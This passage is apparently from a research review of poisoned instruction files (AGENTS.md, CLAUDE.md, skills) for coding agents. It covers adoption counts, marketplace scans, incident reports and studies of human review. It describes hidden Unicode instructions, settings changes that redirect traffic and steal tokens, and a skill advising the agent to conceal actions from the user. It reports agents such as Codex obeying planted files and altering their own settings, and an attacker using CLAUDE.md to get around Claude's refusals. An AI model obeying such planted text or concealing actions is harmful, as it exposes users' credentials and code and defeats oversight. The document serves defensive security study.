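*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) gives the most complete count. It covers all 22,854 public GitHub repositories that, in October 2026, had at least 1,000 stars, were recently active and were written mainly in one of 13 programming languages. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top folder. The share was 40.8% for TypeScript projects and 13.0% for C projects. It also rose with popularity, from 23.2% of repositories with fewer than 5,000 stars to 59.6% of the 89 with more than 100,000.

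A more familiar figure is the AGENTS.md website's count of more than 60,000 projects using the format, which *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) repeats. The count comes without a total number of projects, so it doesn't show what share of them use the format. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has managed the format since December 2025 but doesn't approve the files that projects write in it.

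Zarzycki's census leaves out most of the projects where Sun and colleagues found rules files. Only 94 of its 22,854 repositories had a `.cursorrules` file, and 347 had Cursor's newer rules. Cursor declared the old format legacy in February 2025, which explains part of the difference. But Sun and colleagues' repositories were mostly small, with a median of 29 commits, and many were probably tests or exercises. Zarzycki's study and Jiang and Nam's both excluded forks, so neither can show how often a file spreads through forks.

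### What the files contain, and how they change

An attacker who wants a planted line to blend in can imitate many existing rules. In Zarzycki's sample, 80.9% of projects marked at least one rule as mandatory, and 74.0% of instructions came without a reason. AIShellJack put its planted commands under a heading that marked them as mandatory. A scanner that flagged every mandatory rule would catch those commands, but it would also flag most projects.

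In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 2,303 instruction files from repositories that already used coding agents. They read a sample of 332 closely and found that 75.9% covered testing but only 14.8% covered security. The share for security differs in other studies, partly because they count different things. Jiang and Nam found security guidance in 34% of repositories. In a sample of 65 files, Sun and colleagues found that about 4.4% of the passages they labelled dealt with security and access control, and some of those were general reminders with no concrete instruction. A planted line that weakens a security check would therefore often contradict nothing else in the file.

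The topic figures are less certain than the counts of files. Zarzycki used language models to label 341,852 statements, and the models' labels agreed with one another much more than with a human reader's. The human reader chose the same broad subject as the models in only 43% to 50% of 60 cases.

| Study | Projects covered | Typical length | Changed after creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | Popular and active | Median 818 words | 81.8% |
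| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Already using agents, at least 5 stars | Median 336 to 535 words, by product | 59–67% |
| Jiang and Nam | At least 1 star, no forks | Mean 463 lines | – |
| Sun and colleagues | Mostly small, one maintainer | Median 3.26 KB | 32.7% |

The last column suggests that popular projects keep editing their files while small ones usually leave them unchanged. Someone editing a file might notice a strange line, but most edits only add text. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that the median change to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for every product. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) likewise reports that changes to AGENTS.md files mostly adjusted the instructions. A developer can make such a change without rereading the rest of the file, and there is more to reread as the file grows.

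### Copied lines, and text that tools add

Jiang and Nam found that 28.7% of the lines in their data were exact duplicates. In repositories that weren't complete copies of another, the average was 16.3%, and in the ten with the most copying it was over 96%. Duplicates were more common among lines that told the model how to behave, as planted instructions usually do, than among lines that described the project.

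Zarzycki's figures are much lower. Only 3.4% of projects shared a paragraph with the files of at least two other owners, and 1.0% had a file nearly identical to someone else's. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Zarzycki counted only passages of at least 80 characters, which excludes short lines that two projects could share by coincidence. Partial copying makes an attack less reliable, because a developer who copies only a few lines from a template may leave out the planted one.

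Software writes some of the repeated text. In 93 of the projects in the census, a framework or tool had added its own block to the instruction file. The development server of Next.js, a popular web framework, did this in 44 of them. Its block warns the model that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training.

This makes an attack like NVIDIA's, in which a malicious library wrote an AGENTS.md file, harder to notice. A developer might once have asked how a new block got into her instruction file, but now a well-known framework may have added it for a good reason. The Next.js warning also gives the model a reason to rely on the file over its training, as PackHallu's false "migration" notices were meant to do.

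Coding agents often edit these files themselves. Zarzycki found that 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that changed an instruction file carried a coding agent's signature. The true share is probably higher, because not every tool signs its commits. So an agent's edit to its own instructions doesn't look unusual in a project's history, even if text from a web page or an issue prompted it.

### One filename for many agents

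Projects are moving to the shared format, AGENTS.md. Of the projects that adopted an instruction file from January to August 2025, 73.7% started with CLAUDE.md. From May 2026 on, 60.0% started with AGENTS.md, and many of the rest created both at once. Where both files exist, CLAUDE.md usually just points to AGENTS.md.

An attacker who can change AGENTS.md therefore reaches users of several products with one edit. The census found 4,954 repositories with this file, and 2,566 of them had no CLAUDE.md beside it. Until September 2026, Claude Code would have ignored AGENTS.md in most of those 2,566, but it now reads the file by default. In about 1,500 others, a link or an import gives Claude Code the same text. An edit to AGENTS.md would thus reach Claude Code in roughly four out of five of the 4,954 repositories, as well as Codex and the other agents that read the file.

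The same concentration helps defenders, because a code host or company that wanted to require a second reviewer for instruction files, or search them for hidden characters, could start with two filenames. Checking the top folder for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md would cover 90% of the repositories in the census that had any of the formats Zarzycki looked for, and checking for AGENTS.md alone would cover 74%. Neither check would find files in subfolders, which some agents load and Zarzycki didn't count.

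### Snyk's survey of skills

None of these four studies reports a search for malicious instructions. The security company Snyk did search for them, but in skills. Its report, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, covers 3,984 skills, most or all of them from ClawHub, a marketplace used by the personal agent OpenClaw. Snyk also scanned the 100 most-used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. The report is inconsistent about whether the total includes those 100, but this hardly changes the percentages.

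Snyk researchers scanned a copy of ClawHub from February 2026 with a tool that combines fixed rules with language models used as judges. They reviewed flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 76 were malicious, or 1.9%. These skills installed malware, stole passwords or sent out data. Some contained a link to malware and a request for the agent to install it, some had a harmful command hidden in their installation instructions, and others included instructions for the agent to turn off security measures. At least eight were still available when Snyk published its results.

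The table below shows how often the scanner raised some of its warnings. Snyk rates the first three as critical.

| Warning | Top 100 on skills.sh | All of ClawHub | The 76 malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious download | 0% | 10.9% | 100% |
| Malicious code | 0% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 0% | 2.6% | 91% |
| Careless handling of passwords or keys | 5% | 7.1% | 63% |
| Use of untrusted outside content | 9% | 17.7% | 54% |
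| Code or instructions loaded from an outside address | 2% | 2.9% | 21% |

The researchers reviewed only skills that the scanner had flagged, so any malicious skill it missed couldn't be among the 76. The true number on ClawHub may therefore be higher, and the 100% figures don't mean that the scanner finds every malicious skill.

Snyk's more prominent figure, that 534 of the skills (13.4%) had a critical problem, is much less certain. That is seven times as many as the researchers confirmed. The others may be false alarms, risky skills written in good faith, or attacks that nobody reviewed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say the method has a low false-positive rate but don't give the rate.

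The 76 confirmed skills also came from fewer than 76 attackers. Snyk counted a skill again if someone republished it under a new name or account, and it found that one party had generated more than 40 skills with the same pattern. If all of those are among the 76, that party produced more than half of them.

The clean result for skills.sh fits Snyk's view that curation helps, but the comparison is between the most popular skills on one site and everything on another. If 13.4% of the skills.sh sample had deserved a critical warning, the chance of finding none in 100 would be less than one in a million, so the difference in warnings is very unlikely to be due to chance. The absence of confirmed attacks is weaker evidence, because at ClawHub's rate of 1.9%, a sample of 100 would contain no malicious skill about 15% of the time. Snyk also saw malicious skills with high download counts, so popularity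 isn't a reliable guide for users.

Users also can't rely on a skill's name or label. *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, on ramimac.me, points out that several skills can have the same name and that the meaning of "verified" depends on the marketplace. A skill can also change after someone has checked it. One skill that Snyk examined, for the social network Moltbook, runs every few hours and contains instructions to fetch a new copy of itself from the site. Whoever controls the site can therefore change the behavior of every agent that uses the skill, without another review.

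The 1.9% figure can't be used as an estimate for AGENTS.md files. Anyone can upload a skill to an open marketplace, and several hundred new ones appeared each day in early February 2026, but an attacker normally has to persuade a maintainer to accept a file into an established project. Snyk also counted skills rather than installations, so even for ClawHub the figure isn't the chance that a user had installed a malicious skill.

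Surveys by different companies are hard to compare because each scanner uses different criteria for what counts as a problem. Check Point found security problems in 40% of the 10,000 MCP servers it examined, according to a Finnish news report by ETN. ETN didn't explain what counted as a problem, so readers can't tell whether MCP servers are more dangerous than skills or whether Check Point's test was stricter.

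### Settings files published by accident

Check Point also reports that 428 of about 46,500 published software packages included a local Claude Code settings file. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* describes the scan in more detail. Lakera's program monitored npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and searched each new or updated package for `.claude/settings.local.json`.

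When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, the developer can choose to always allow it, and Claude Code then saves the exact command in the file, including any password or access key it contains. npm builds a package from the project's folder, and by default it doesn't leave this file out or warn that it is there. A developer who doesn't know about the file can therefore publish it with her next release.

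Of the files in the 428 packages, 33 contained credentials, about one in 13. The credentials included keys for publishing to npm, GitHub access tokens and, in at least one case, a full set of npm login details. An attacker with a publishing key could release a poisoned version of the key owner's package. ETN writes that the keys still worked, but Lakera doesn't mention testing them.

This is evidence of leakage and careless handling, not of poisoning. The developers created the files and shared them unintentionally, and Lakera doesn't report any planted by an attacker. The scan covered only packages that changed while it was running, so the 0.9% share may not hold for the whole registry. Still, hundreds of developers published a settings file without noticing, and presumably many of the people who downloaded the packages didn't notice it either.

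Instruction files can leak information in the same way. Sun and colleagues found rules files that contained links to private workspaces and file paths from a developer's own computer. One file gave "banana" as the default signing key, which a program uses to prove that a login is genuine.

### Hidden characters in public instruction files

None of the studies cited here reports a search of public repositories' instruction files for invisible characters, so they don't show how common hidden instructions are. GitHub's 2021 scan predates these files. The closest evidence is Johann Rehberger's scan of two skill collections, which found no hidden instructions.

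A first count of files with hidden characters would be fairly easy. Zarzycki has published the repository, path and version of every file in the census, so another researcher could download the same files, search them for tag characters and bidirectional controls, and set aside the legitimate uses by hand. The search would also need to include the template collections and the small projects that copy from them, because a hidden line is most likely to survive in a file that only one person ever looks at.

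## Incident reports: poisoned files found in use

In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported that a poisoned AGENTS.md file had led a customer's coding agent to try to install malware. Other reports since late 2025 describe attackers who hid text in rules files, replaced a project's CLAUDE.md or planted settings that run commands. Few of these reports show whether an agent followed what the attacker put in the file, though most show what the attacker put there.

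### An AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

Forever's monitoring software for AI agents stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years, and that npm has since removed it. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, wanted to know where the agent had got the instruction to install it.

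It came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file targeted Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Forever blocked the package before it ran, according to Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex*. The incident shows that a poisoned file can influence an agent in everyday use, but not that this one did any damage.

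Forever published its report, *Markdown Is the New Executable*, on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Forever claims in the subtitle that attackers are dropping malicious instruction files into Downloads folders from the web, but its evidence doesn't establish this. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers couldn't determine how the file had arrived and assumed that a browser had downloaded it from a website. It could also have come from an archive that the customer unpacked.

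The assumption is plausible because a web page can start a download by itself. By default, Chrome, Edge and Firefox save downloads to this folder without asking where to put them, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*. Forever's test page saved the file when the visitor left. The news site BleepingComputer confirmed that a demonstration with harmless contents downloaded a file. The operating system would ask the user before running a downloaded program for the first time, but it doesn't ask about a Markdown file, which can't run by itself.

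The file does nothing unless someone starts an agent in the Downloads folder. About half of Forever's customers do this at least sometimes, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on their computers. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent could itself visit the malicious page and download the file. These figures measure exposure among one company's customers, and the press accounts describe only one poisoned file.

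### Forever's tests of Codex and Claude Code

Weizman and Samet then tried the attack themselves. The table separates what they observed on the customer's computer from what they produced in their tests.

| Step | On the customer's computer | In Forever's tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file reaches Downloads | Already there, origin unknown | A test web page saved it |
| The agent follows it | Tried to install function-color | Codex complied in more than 90% of attempts |
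| The package runs | Blocked | A harmless stand-in in most tests; the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine |
| Claude Code's traffic goes to another server | Not part of the incident | About 50% of attempts, with a file the researchers wrote |

Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. In the tests, the researchers started Codex in that folder and gave it a task. Codex first added a server called "project tools" to its settings and installed the package named in AGENTS.md. The stand-in package opened the calculator. The altered settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders also loaded the attacker's server.

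The file was 13 KB, or roughly 2,000 words, more than twice the median in Zarzycki's census of popular projects. Weizman and Samet say its length and mundane tone helped the attack, because Codex refuses a short request to install a package. Their account supports Waizman's suspicion that a disguised command might get past Codex's refusals.

The 90% figure may overstate the risk for a Codex developer who leaves the sandbox on and reads each approval request. Playtech notes that the attack's success depends on the agent's configuration and permissions, and that the planted text presented ways around some protections as routine setup. In Kaplan's test in March, Codex's default sandbox kept its settings read-only.

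For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md file containing a request for a small settings change. The stated purpose was to use a company's internal gateway, but the change sent Claude Code's requests to the researchers' server. Each request carried the user's login token, which let the researchers take over the account. When Claude Code next started in that folder, they could pose as the model and send commands for Claude Code to run. In about a fifth of tests, they ran code in the same session by getting Claude Code to start a helper agent, which connected to their server immediately.

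Press accounts differ on what happened in 50% of attempts. Help Net Security applies the figure to the settings change, while Mynavi News applies it to running code sent from the server. TechRadar also confuses the incident with the tests by saying the customer's file contained instructions to steal tokens. Weizman and Samet found Claude much harder to fool, but the two rates aren't a direct comparison of the products because the files and goals differed.

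### Whether there is anything to patch

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working correctly, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page. According to Clubic, both vendors advise developers to start the agent in the project's folder, never in Downloads, and to keep approvals and the sandbox on.

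The phishing comparison also supports the opposite view, because browser makers warn users about known phishing pages. An agent could likewise ignore instruction files in Downloads unless the user asked for them, or ask the user again when a new one appeared in a trusted folder. In this attack, the user may have trusted the folder before the file arrived. Cursor once had a similar problem, when approval of an MCP server still applied after someone changed its command.

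In both of Forever's attacks, the agent also changed its own settings. Vendors can restrict such changes in software without judging whether a line in AGENTS.md is malicious. Forever's argument is sound for the instruction file but weaker for the settings.

### TrapDoor: hidden text as an extra

The security company Socket identified TrapDoor, a campaign against cryptocurrency and AI developers, in May 2026. Noqta dates the first sighting to 22 May and counts 34 malicious packages (21 on npm, seven on PyPI and six on Crates.io) in more than 384 versions. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes packages that posed as developer tools and security scanners. They stole wallet keys, access tokens and passwords.

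The packages also planted altered .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md files. These used zero-width characters to hide instructions for the agent to run what looked like a security scan, which would find the developer's secrets and send them out. The attackers also sent malicious pull requests to five AI projects, including LangChain and the coding agent OpenHands.

It isn't clear that the hidden text ever worked. VPNCentral's *TrapDoor Campaign Uses Malicious npm, PyPI, and Crates.io Packages* describes this part of the campaign as an experiment that may not work consistently across tools. OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026) attributes the theft to prompt injection in Claude and Cursor. But that entry is an AI-generated summary, and the packages didn't need an agent to steal anything. Some of the npm packages ran their code after installation,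 and the Python ones could run theirs when imported.

Models in Graves's experiment rarely followed hidden text when given no hints, so most agents would probably have ignored TrapDoor's message if it used a similar encoding. The attackers still lost little by trying, since the malware was already on the developer's machine.

Socket's median detection time was under five and a half minutes, which would have limited installations if the registries then acted quickly. However, removing a package from a registry does not repair any rules files the package has already altered.

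### Files that run without the model

Vaughan (2026) describes a supply-chain worm called Miasma in a personal blog post from June. A worm is malware that copies itself to new targets, and Miasma targeted the files of several coding agents, including Windsurf's rules. Vaughan notes that Claude Code's hooks and Visual Studio Code's automatic tasks don't depend on the model, unlike AGENTS.md.

Google has confirmed a malicious file of the kind that runs directly. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) describe a `tasks.json` file in the `.cursor` folder of a project called "coding-challenge". When someone opens the project in an editor such as Visual Studio Code, the file causes code to be downloaded from GitHub's text-sharing service and run. Someone submitted the file to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, on 19 March 2026, and it went undetected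 for several days.

An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, verified that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to a hacking group it tracks. The downloaded code closely resembled code used in campaigns often attributed to North Korea, in which attackers send IT workers fake technical tests. Such tests suit a file that runs on opening, because job applicants have a good reason to open a stranger's project. The report doesn't give the number of victims.

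### An attacker that replaced CLAUDE.md

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked public projects by sending them pull requests. The account claimed to be an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In most attacks, it used flaws in the projects' automated workflows to run a malicious script.

*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) reports at least seven target repositories. Datadog, whose own repository was a target, later counted 16 pull requests across nine repositories in six organisations. On 1 March, the open-source security foundation OpenSSF (2026) warned that the campaign was exploiting projects and had compromised several well-known ones.

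On 28 February, the attacker tried a different method on ambient-code/platform, which used Claude Code to review pull requests. The first pull request replaced 109 lines of CLAUDE.md with friendly, casual instructions that told Claude to add a note to the project's README announcing a successful prompt injection, commit the change and post a fake approval. The second pull request disguised its instructions as review guidelines.

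The project's workflow loaded the attacker's version of CLAUDE.md both times. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, refused to follow the instructions and posted warnings about both attacks in its reviews. Orca Security also lists the attempt as detected and blocked.

This is encouraging, but the attack was easier to recognise than many others. A reviewing agent can see in the diff that a stranger has just replaced CLAUDE.md, and Claude's displayed reasoning mentioned this. An agent that loads the file at the start of an ordinary session doesn't see the change. Opus 4.5 also did better as a reviewer than as an agent in SKILL-INJECT. Two attempts by one attacker are too few to establish a success rate.

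The workflow's tool restrictions provided some additional protection. Claude could view pull requests and post comments, but it couldn't write files or use Git. If it had complied, it couldn't have committed the README change, but it could have posted the fake approval.

The attacker did much more damage to the vulnerability scanner Trivy, in an attack that didn't use an instruction file. The attacker stole an access token from one of Trivy's automated workflows and used the token to push a change 19 minutes later. Sharma cites a disclosure by Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, that someone used the token to make the repository private and delete years of releases.

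### Malicious files with no known victims

Researchers have found other suspicious agent files without learning who used them. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a skill on VirusTotal that instructed the agent to send API keys, tokens and configuration files to an outside address. Like the Rules File Backdoor, it used a pretext, in this case maintenance, and advised the agent not to tell the user. The skill stayed active for nearly two months without any antivirus detecting it. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, but this does not show that anyone installed it.

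They also found two settings files that sent Claude Code's requests to outside companies. Forever later demonstrated the same redirection, but these files may have had a more ordinary purpose. One company sold access through online marketplaces and accepted only cryptocurrency, so a developer could have installed its settings herself to use Claude more cheaply. Each file also supplied an API key, which would be unnecessary if an attacker only wanted to steal the developer's key. Even so, a company she knew little about could read her prompts and code.

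Mitiga's *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026) reports a live instruction file that directed the agent to copy a developer's prompts and send them to an outside address. The security company found it by scanning more than 50,000 files from over 7,000 public repositories between April and June 2026. The collection also included some of Mitiga's own synthetic attacks. A developer's prompts can describe unreleased products or contain pasted passwords, so they are worth stealing even if the agent never runs malware.

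Mitiga also found many settings that redirected Claude Code's requests, and concludes that attackers are probably already intercepting traffic. That conclusion is uncertain, because some developers may redirect their requests deliberately. Mitiga warns that some of the settings its scanner flags are intentional, and it didn't measure whether anyone had exploited the files it found.

### GlassWorm and the Mexican intrusion

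Two better-known cases involve invisible characters or CLAUDE.md but aren't examples of poisoned instructions. The first, GlassWorm, is a worm that spreads through Visual Studio Code extensions. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reports that it compromised seven extensions on the Open VSX marketplace on 17 October 2025, with more than 10,700 downloads. Koi Security noticed strange behaviour in one of them, CodeJoy. According to Techzine, the company Wiz had already alerted the marketplace.

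GlassWorm used invisible Unicode characters to hide program code. SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Attack Targets VS Code Extensions With ‘GlassWorm’ Malware* reports that the malware stole npm and GitHub credentials and targeted 49 cryptocurrency extensions. GlassWorm returned within weeks, and ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* (2025) lists three more VS Code extensions with over 10,000 combined downloads.

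The computer runs GlassWorm's code, so no model has to read or obey the hidden characters. GlassWorm shows that attackers now use invisible text to get past human reviewers, a practice that the 2021 scans for Trojan Source had not found. But it is weak evidence that a hidden sentence in AGENTS.md would work on a model.

In the second case, one person broke into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, citing a 2026 Check Point report, reports that the attacker used Claude Code for the intrusion and GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. Claude refused at first. The attacker then put instructions for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) into a CLAUDE.md file, which later sessions loaded automatically. Over 34 sessions, the attacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands.

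The attacker who wrote this file was also the user, so the file wasn't poisoned. It does show how a file can keep influencing an agent across sessions, because the attacker didn't have to overcome Claude's refusal again in every session. As the user, the attacker could also rephrase a request whenever Claude didn't readily comply, which someone who plants a file in a stranger's project usually can't do.

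### Whether attackers use researchers' methods

The table lists each case by the kind of file and the result. "None reported" means that the reports don't mention hidden text.

| Case | Date | File | Hidden text | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads folder | October 2026 | Instruction file | None reported | Agent tried to install malware; blocked | Forever |
| TrapDoor | May 2026 | Instruction files | Yes | Packages stole credentials; effect on agents unclear | Socket |
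| Miasma | June 2026 | Instruction and settings files | None reported | Worm targeted several agents | Vaughan |
| Coding challenge | March 2026 | Settings file | None reported | Runs the attacker's code; victims unknown | Google, with Mandiant |
| hackerbot-claw | February 2026 | Instruction file | No | Claude refused twice | Sharma; Orca Security |
| Credential-stealing skill | By May 2026 | Skill | None reported | Victims unknown | Google |
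| Prompt theft | April–June 2026 | Instruction file | None reported | Live file; exploitation not measured | Mitiga |
| GlassWorm | October–November 2025 | Extension code | Yes | Malware ran without a model | Koi Security; ThaiCERT |
| Mexican intrusion | Reported in 2026 | Attacker's own instruction file | None reported | Nine agencies breached | Check Point |

Attackers have used several methods that researchers had already demonstrated. TrapDoor hid text in rules files 14 months after Pillar published the Rules File Backdoor. Its packages altered instruction files about a month after NVIDIA described a library that did the same. In Forever's tests, the file in the Downloads folder got Codex to change its own settings, much as Rehberger had done with Copilot in 2025. The attackers may not have copied the researchers, since the ideas are simple and researchers had sometimes kept them confidential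 for months.

In many cases, the attackers used agent files alongside methods that already worked. TrapDoor's packages could steal credentials without an agent, and hackerbot-claw compromised most of its targets through ordinary workflow flaws. Adding a rules file to such a campaign takes almost no effort, so its presence doesn't show that the attacker found it effective. The Downloads file is stronger evidence of effectiveness, because Forever detected the agent trying to install the package.

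None of these reports describes an attacker who used bidirectional controls in an instruction file or got an agent to write subtly insecure code. Attackers may prefer stealing credentials because it benefits them sooner, but insecure code would also be harder to discover. Forever noticed its case because the agent requested a package already known to be malicious. If the file had instead caused the agent to leave out a security check, there would have been no such request to notice.

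## Studies of human review: what reviewers see and miss

Monitoring software, not a person reading AGENTS.md, caught the attack in the Downloads folder. Yet vendors rely heavily on human review, as Cursor's and GitHub's replies to Pillar showed, and few studies have tested how well it works. A reviewer can miss a planted instruction because her screen doesn't show it, or because she reads it and it looks like the rest of the file.

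### One file in five views

Suppose a pull request adds an AGENTS.md file to a project. Along with ordinary rules, the file contains a sentence in tag characters, an instruction in an HTML comment, a link to a setup guide with a harmful step, and a plain English request to upload the build log to an outside address. A reviewer might look at the file in five ways. The last row of the table shows what the model receives.

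| View | Tag characters | HTML comment | Linked guide | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text on GitHub | Invisible, but GitHub warns about the file | Visible | Only the link | Visible |
| Rendered Markdown | Invisible | Missing | Only the link's text | Visible |
| Pull-request diff | Invisible; no documented warning | Visible | Only the link, unless the guide is in the same pull request | Visible |
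| Visual Studio Code | Invisible, with no highlighting by default in Markdown | Visible | Only the link | Visible |
| The agent's summary | Only if the agent mentions it | Only if the agent mentions it | Only if the agent mentions it | Only if the agent mentions it |
| The model's input | Present unless software filters it | Depends on the agent | Present if the agent opens the link | Present |

GitHub shows Markdown files in rendered form first, and this view leaves out the most. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills, searched for instructions hidden in HTML comments as well as in invisible characters. Visual Studio Code users can set every Markdown file to open as a preview. Since July 2026, they can also switch a diff to the Markdown editor, according to GitHub (2026). Both options make long documents easier to read, but reviewers who use them should also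 check the raw text.

A diff normally shows the comment because it displays the file's source. But it shows only the changed lines and a few around them, so a planted line already in the file won't appear when someone edits another part. GitHub also collapses very large files and files that a project marks as generated, and a reviewer can approve the change without opening them. Instruction files are particularly at risk because they often arrive in large changes.

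None of these views shows the contents of a linked document. *AgentSpy* (2026) makes the same point about scripts in the SKILL-INJECT benchmark, noting that a reviewer who reads only SKILL.md won't see the harmful commands if the file just tells the agent to run a script. The reviewer can open a script that comes with the skill, but one that the agent downloads may change after the review.

Moving an instruction behind a link doesn't necessarily make the agent less likely to follow it. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in READMEs, the documents that introduce a project and explain how to install it. The instructions told the agent to send out private files. In the main test, an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, uploaded the file in six of seven trials when the instruction was in the README itself, in all seven when it was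 one or two links away, and in three of seven when it was four links away. The researchers suggest limiting agents to one level of links, but agents could still reach instructions one link away, which the tested agent followed in every trial.

The agent's summary describes the work, not the instruction file. In the Rules File Backdoor, Cursor added a script to a web page and didn't mention the script. Karliner worries that developers will trust such output too readily, a habit known as automation bias, but didn't test whether they do. A summary can help, as in the experiment on missing security checks, where Claude Code named the planted file. But if a summary contains no warning, a developer can't conclude that the file is clean.

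Reviewers sometimes see more than the model receives. Claude Code removes block-level HTML comments from CLAUDE.md at launch, so someone reading the raw text sees lines that the model doesn't receive at that point. With tag characters, the model usually receives text that the reviewer can't see. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reports that the editor's own model, SWE-1, seemed to receive the characters but couldn't interpret them as instructions, while other models available in the editor followed them reliably. Switching models could therefore make a harmless file harmful without changing how it looks to the developer.

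### GitHub's warning about hidden text

Since 1 May 2025, GitHub has shown a warning when a file contains hidden Unicode text. In its announcement, GitHub cites Pillar's research and says such text can make code appear one way and "be interpreted another way, especially by AI". As with its 2021 warning about bidirectional text, GitHub advises the reviewer to check the characters in an editor that reveals them, such as Visual Studio Code. The announcement doesn't mention decoding the hidden text or blocking the change, so the reviewer has to decode the text and decide whether to block the change.

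The announcement also doesn't mention pull-request diffs. It describes a warning about "a file's contents" on github.com, while Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks* describes the change more broadly as highlighting in the web interface. Whether the warning covers diffs matters because Pillar had found that the characters were invisible on the pull-request pages where maintainers approve new rules. A reviewer who sees no warning in a diff should open the changed file before concluding that it contains no hidden text.

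GitHub's advice to use Visual Studio Code may not help with instruction files. The editor has highlighted invisible and look-alike characters by default since late 2021, but Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) states that "Markdown documents are not highlighted by default", and AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md are all Markdown. If that default still applies, a reviewer who follows GitHub's advice will see nothing unusual in the file and may dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

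A team that knows about this exception can fix it, because the editor allows different highlighting settings for each language. A later release, described in Visual Studio Code's *January 2022 (version 1.64)* (2022), reduced false alarms by exempting characters common in the user's display language or operating-system language. A Cyrillic letter that imitates a Latin one might therefore go unmarked on a computer set to Russian.

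The 2021 release notes recommend reviewing unfamiliar code in Restricted Mode, where the editor highlights every character outside the basic English set. They don't specify whether this highlighting overrides the exception for Markdown. By July 2026, the editor also let people browse a new folder before deciding whether to trust it, according to GitHub (2026). Developers can then read AGENTS.md before answering the trust prompt, but they still need a view that shows everything in the file.

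### A changed letter at curl

An unannounced test at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows that experienced developers can miss a character that is hard to recognise. curl's *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025) recounts that the contributor James Fuller submitted a large cleanup of the project's scripts in which he had replaced a letter in one web address with a look-alike from another alphabet. No reviewer commented on it, and none of the project's automatic checks caught it. Fuller revealed the substitution later in a presentation.

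When curl's lead developer reproduced the trick by replacing a "g" with an Armenian letter, GitHub's diff marked the line as changed, but the old and new versions looked identical. In a large cleanup, a reviewer could easily assume that only the spacing had changed. Gitea, a rival to GitHub, flagged the unusual character in a similar example.

GitHub already warned about hidden text when curl published its account on 16 May 2025, but the warning didn't help because look-alike letters are visible. Later that day, GitHub told curl it was working on a fix. In the meantime, curl added an automatic check for unexpected characters.

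This is good evidence that ordinary review can fail, because the maintainers were reviewing a real change and didn't know it was a test. But it was only one change, and curl doesn't report how many people read the line. Fuller was also already a contributor, so his colleagues may have checked his work less closely than a stranger's. The trick would suit instruction files well, since many contain addresses of tools or documentation, and one changed letter could send an agent to the wrong site.

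### Fifteen people read three documents each

A small study in Kao and colleagues' paper is the closest thing to a controlled test of people reading planted instructions. Their benchmark, ReadSecBench, contains 500 READMEs from real GitHub projects, each with an added instruction that would leak private data. One researcher wrote each instruction into the setup or requirements section, and two others checked that it was plausible for that project. The instructions were in plain text, with no invisible characters.

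The researchers recruited 15 people aged 23 to 30 from one European university. Six studied or worked in computer science, four in electrical engineering, three in management information systems and two in robotics. All had used READMEs before. The researchers gave each person three of the documents and asked them to identify sentences to clarify, revise or remove.

No participant identified the planted instruction as suspicious in any of the 45 reviews. In 24 reviews, the participant didn't remark on it. In 18, the participant commented only on grammar or unnatural phrasing. In the remaining three, the participant had a vague sense that something was inappropriate or dangerous but didn't point to the instruction.

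Kao and colleagues presented the task as a check for clarity because, they argue, asking participants to look for attacks would have made them more alert than developers usually are. That is reasonable for studying everyday reading, but it doesn't show what happens when a maintainer reviews a stranger's AGENTS.md with security in mind. Fifteen participants are also too few to support the paper's conclusion that the instructions were "undetectable by humans" under these conditions. Even if one in ten such readers would notice the instruction, all 15 would miss it about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵).

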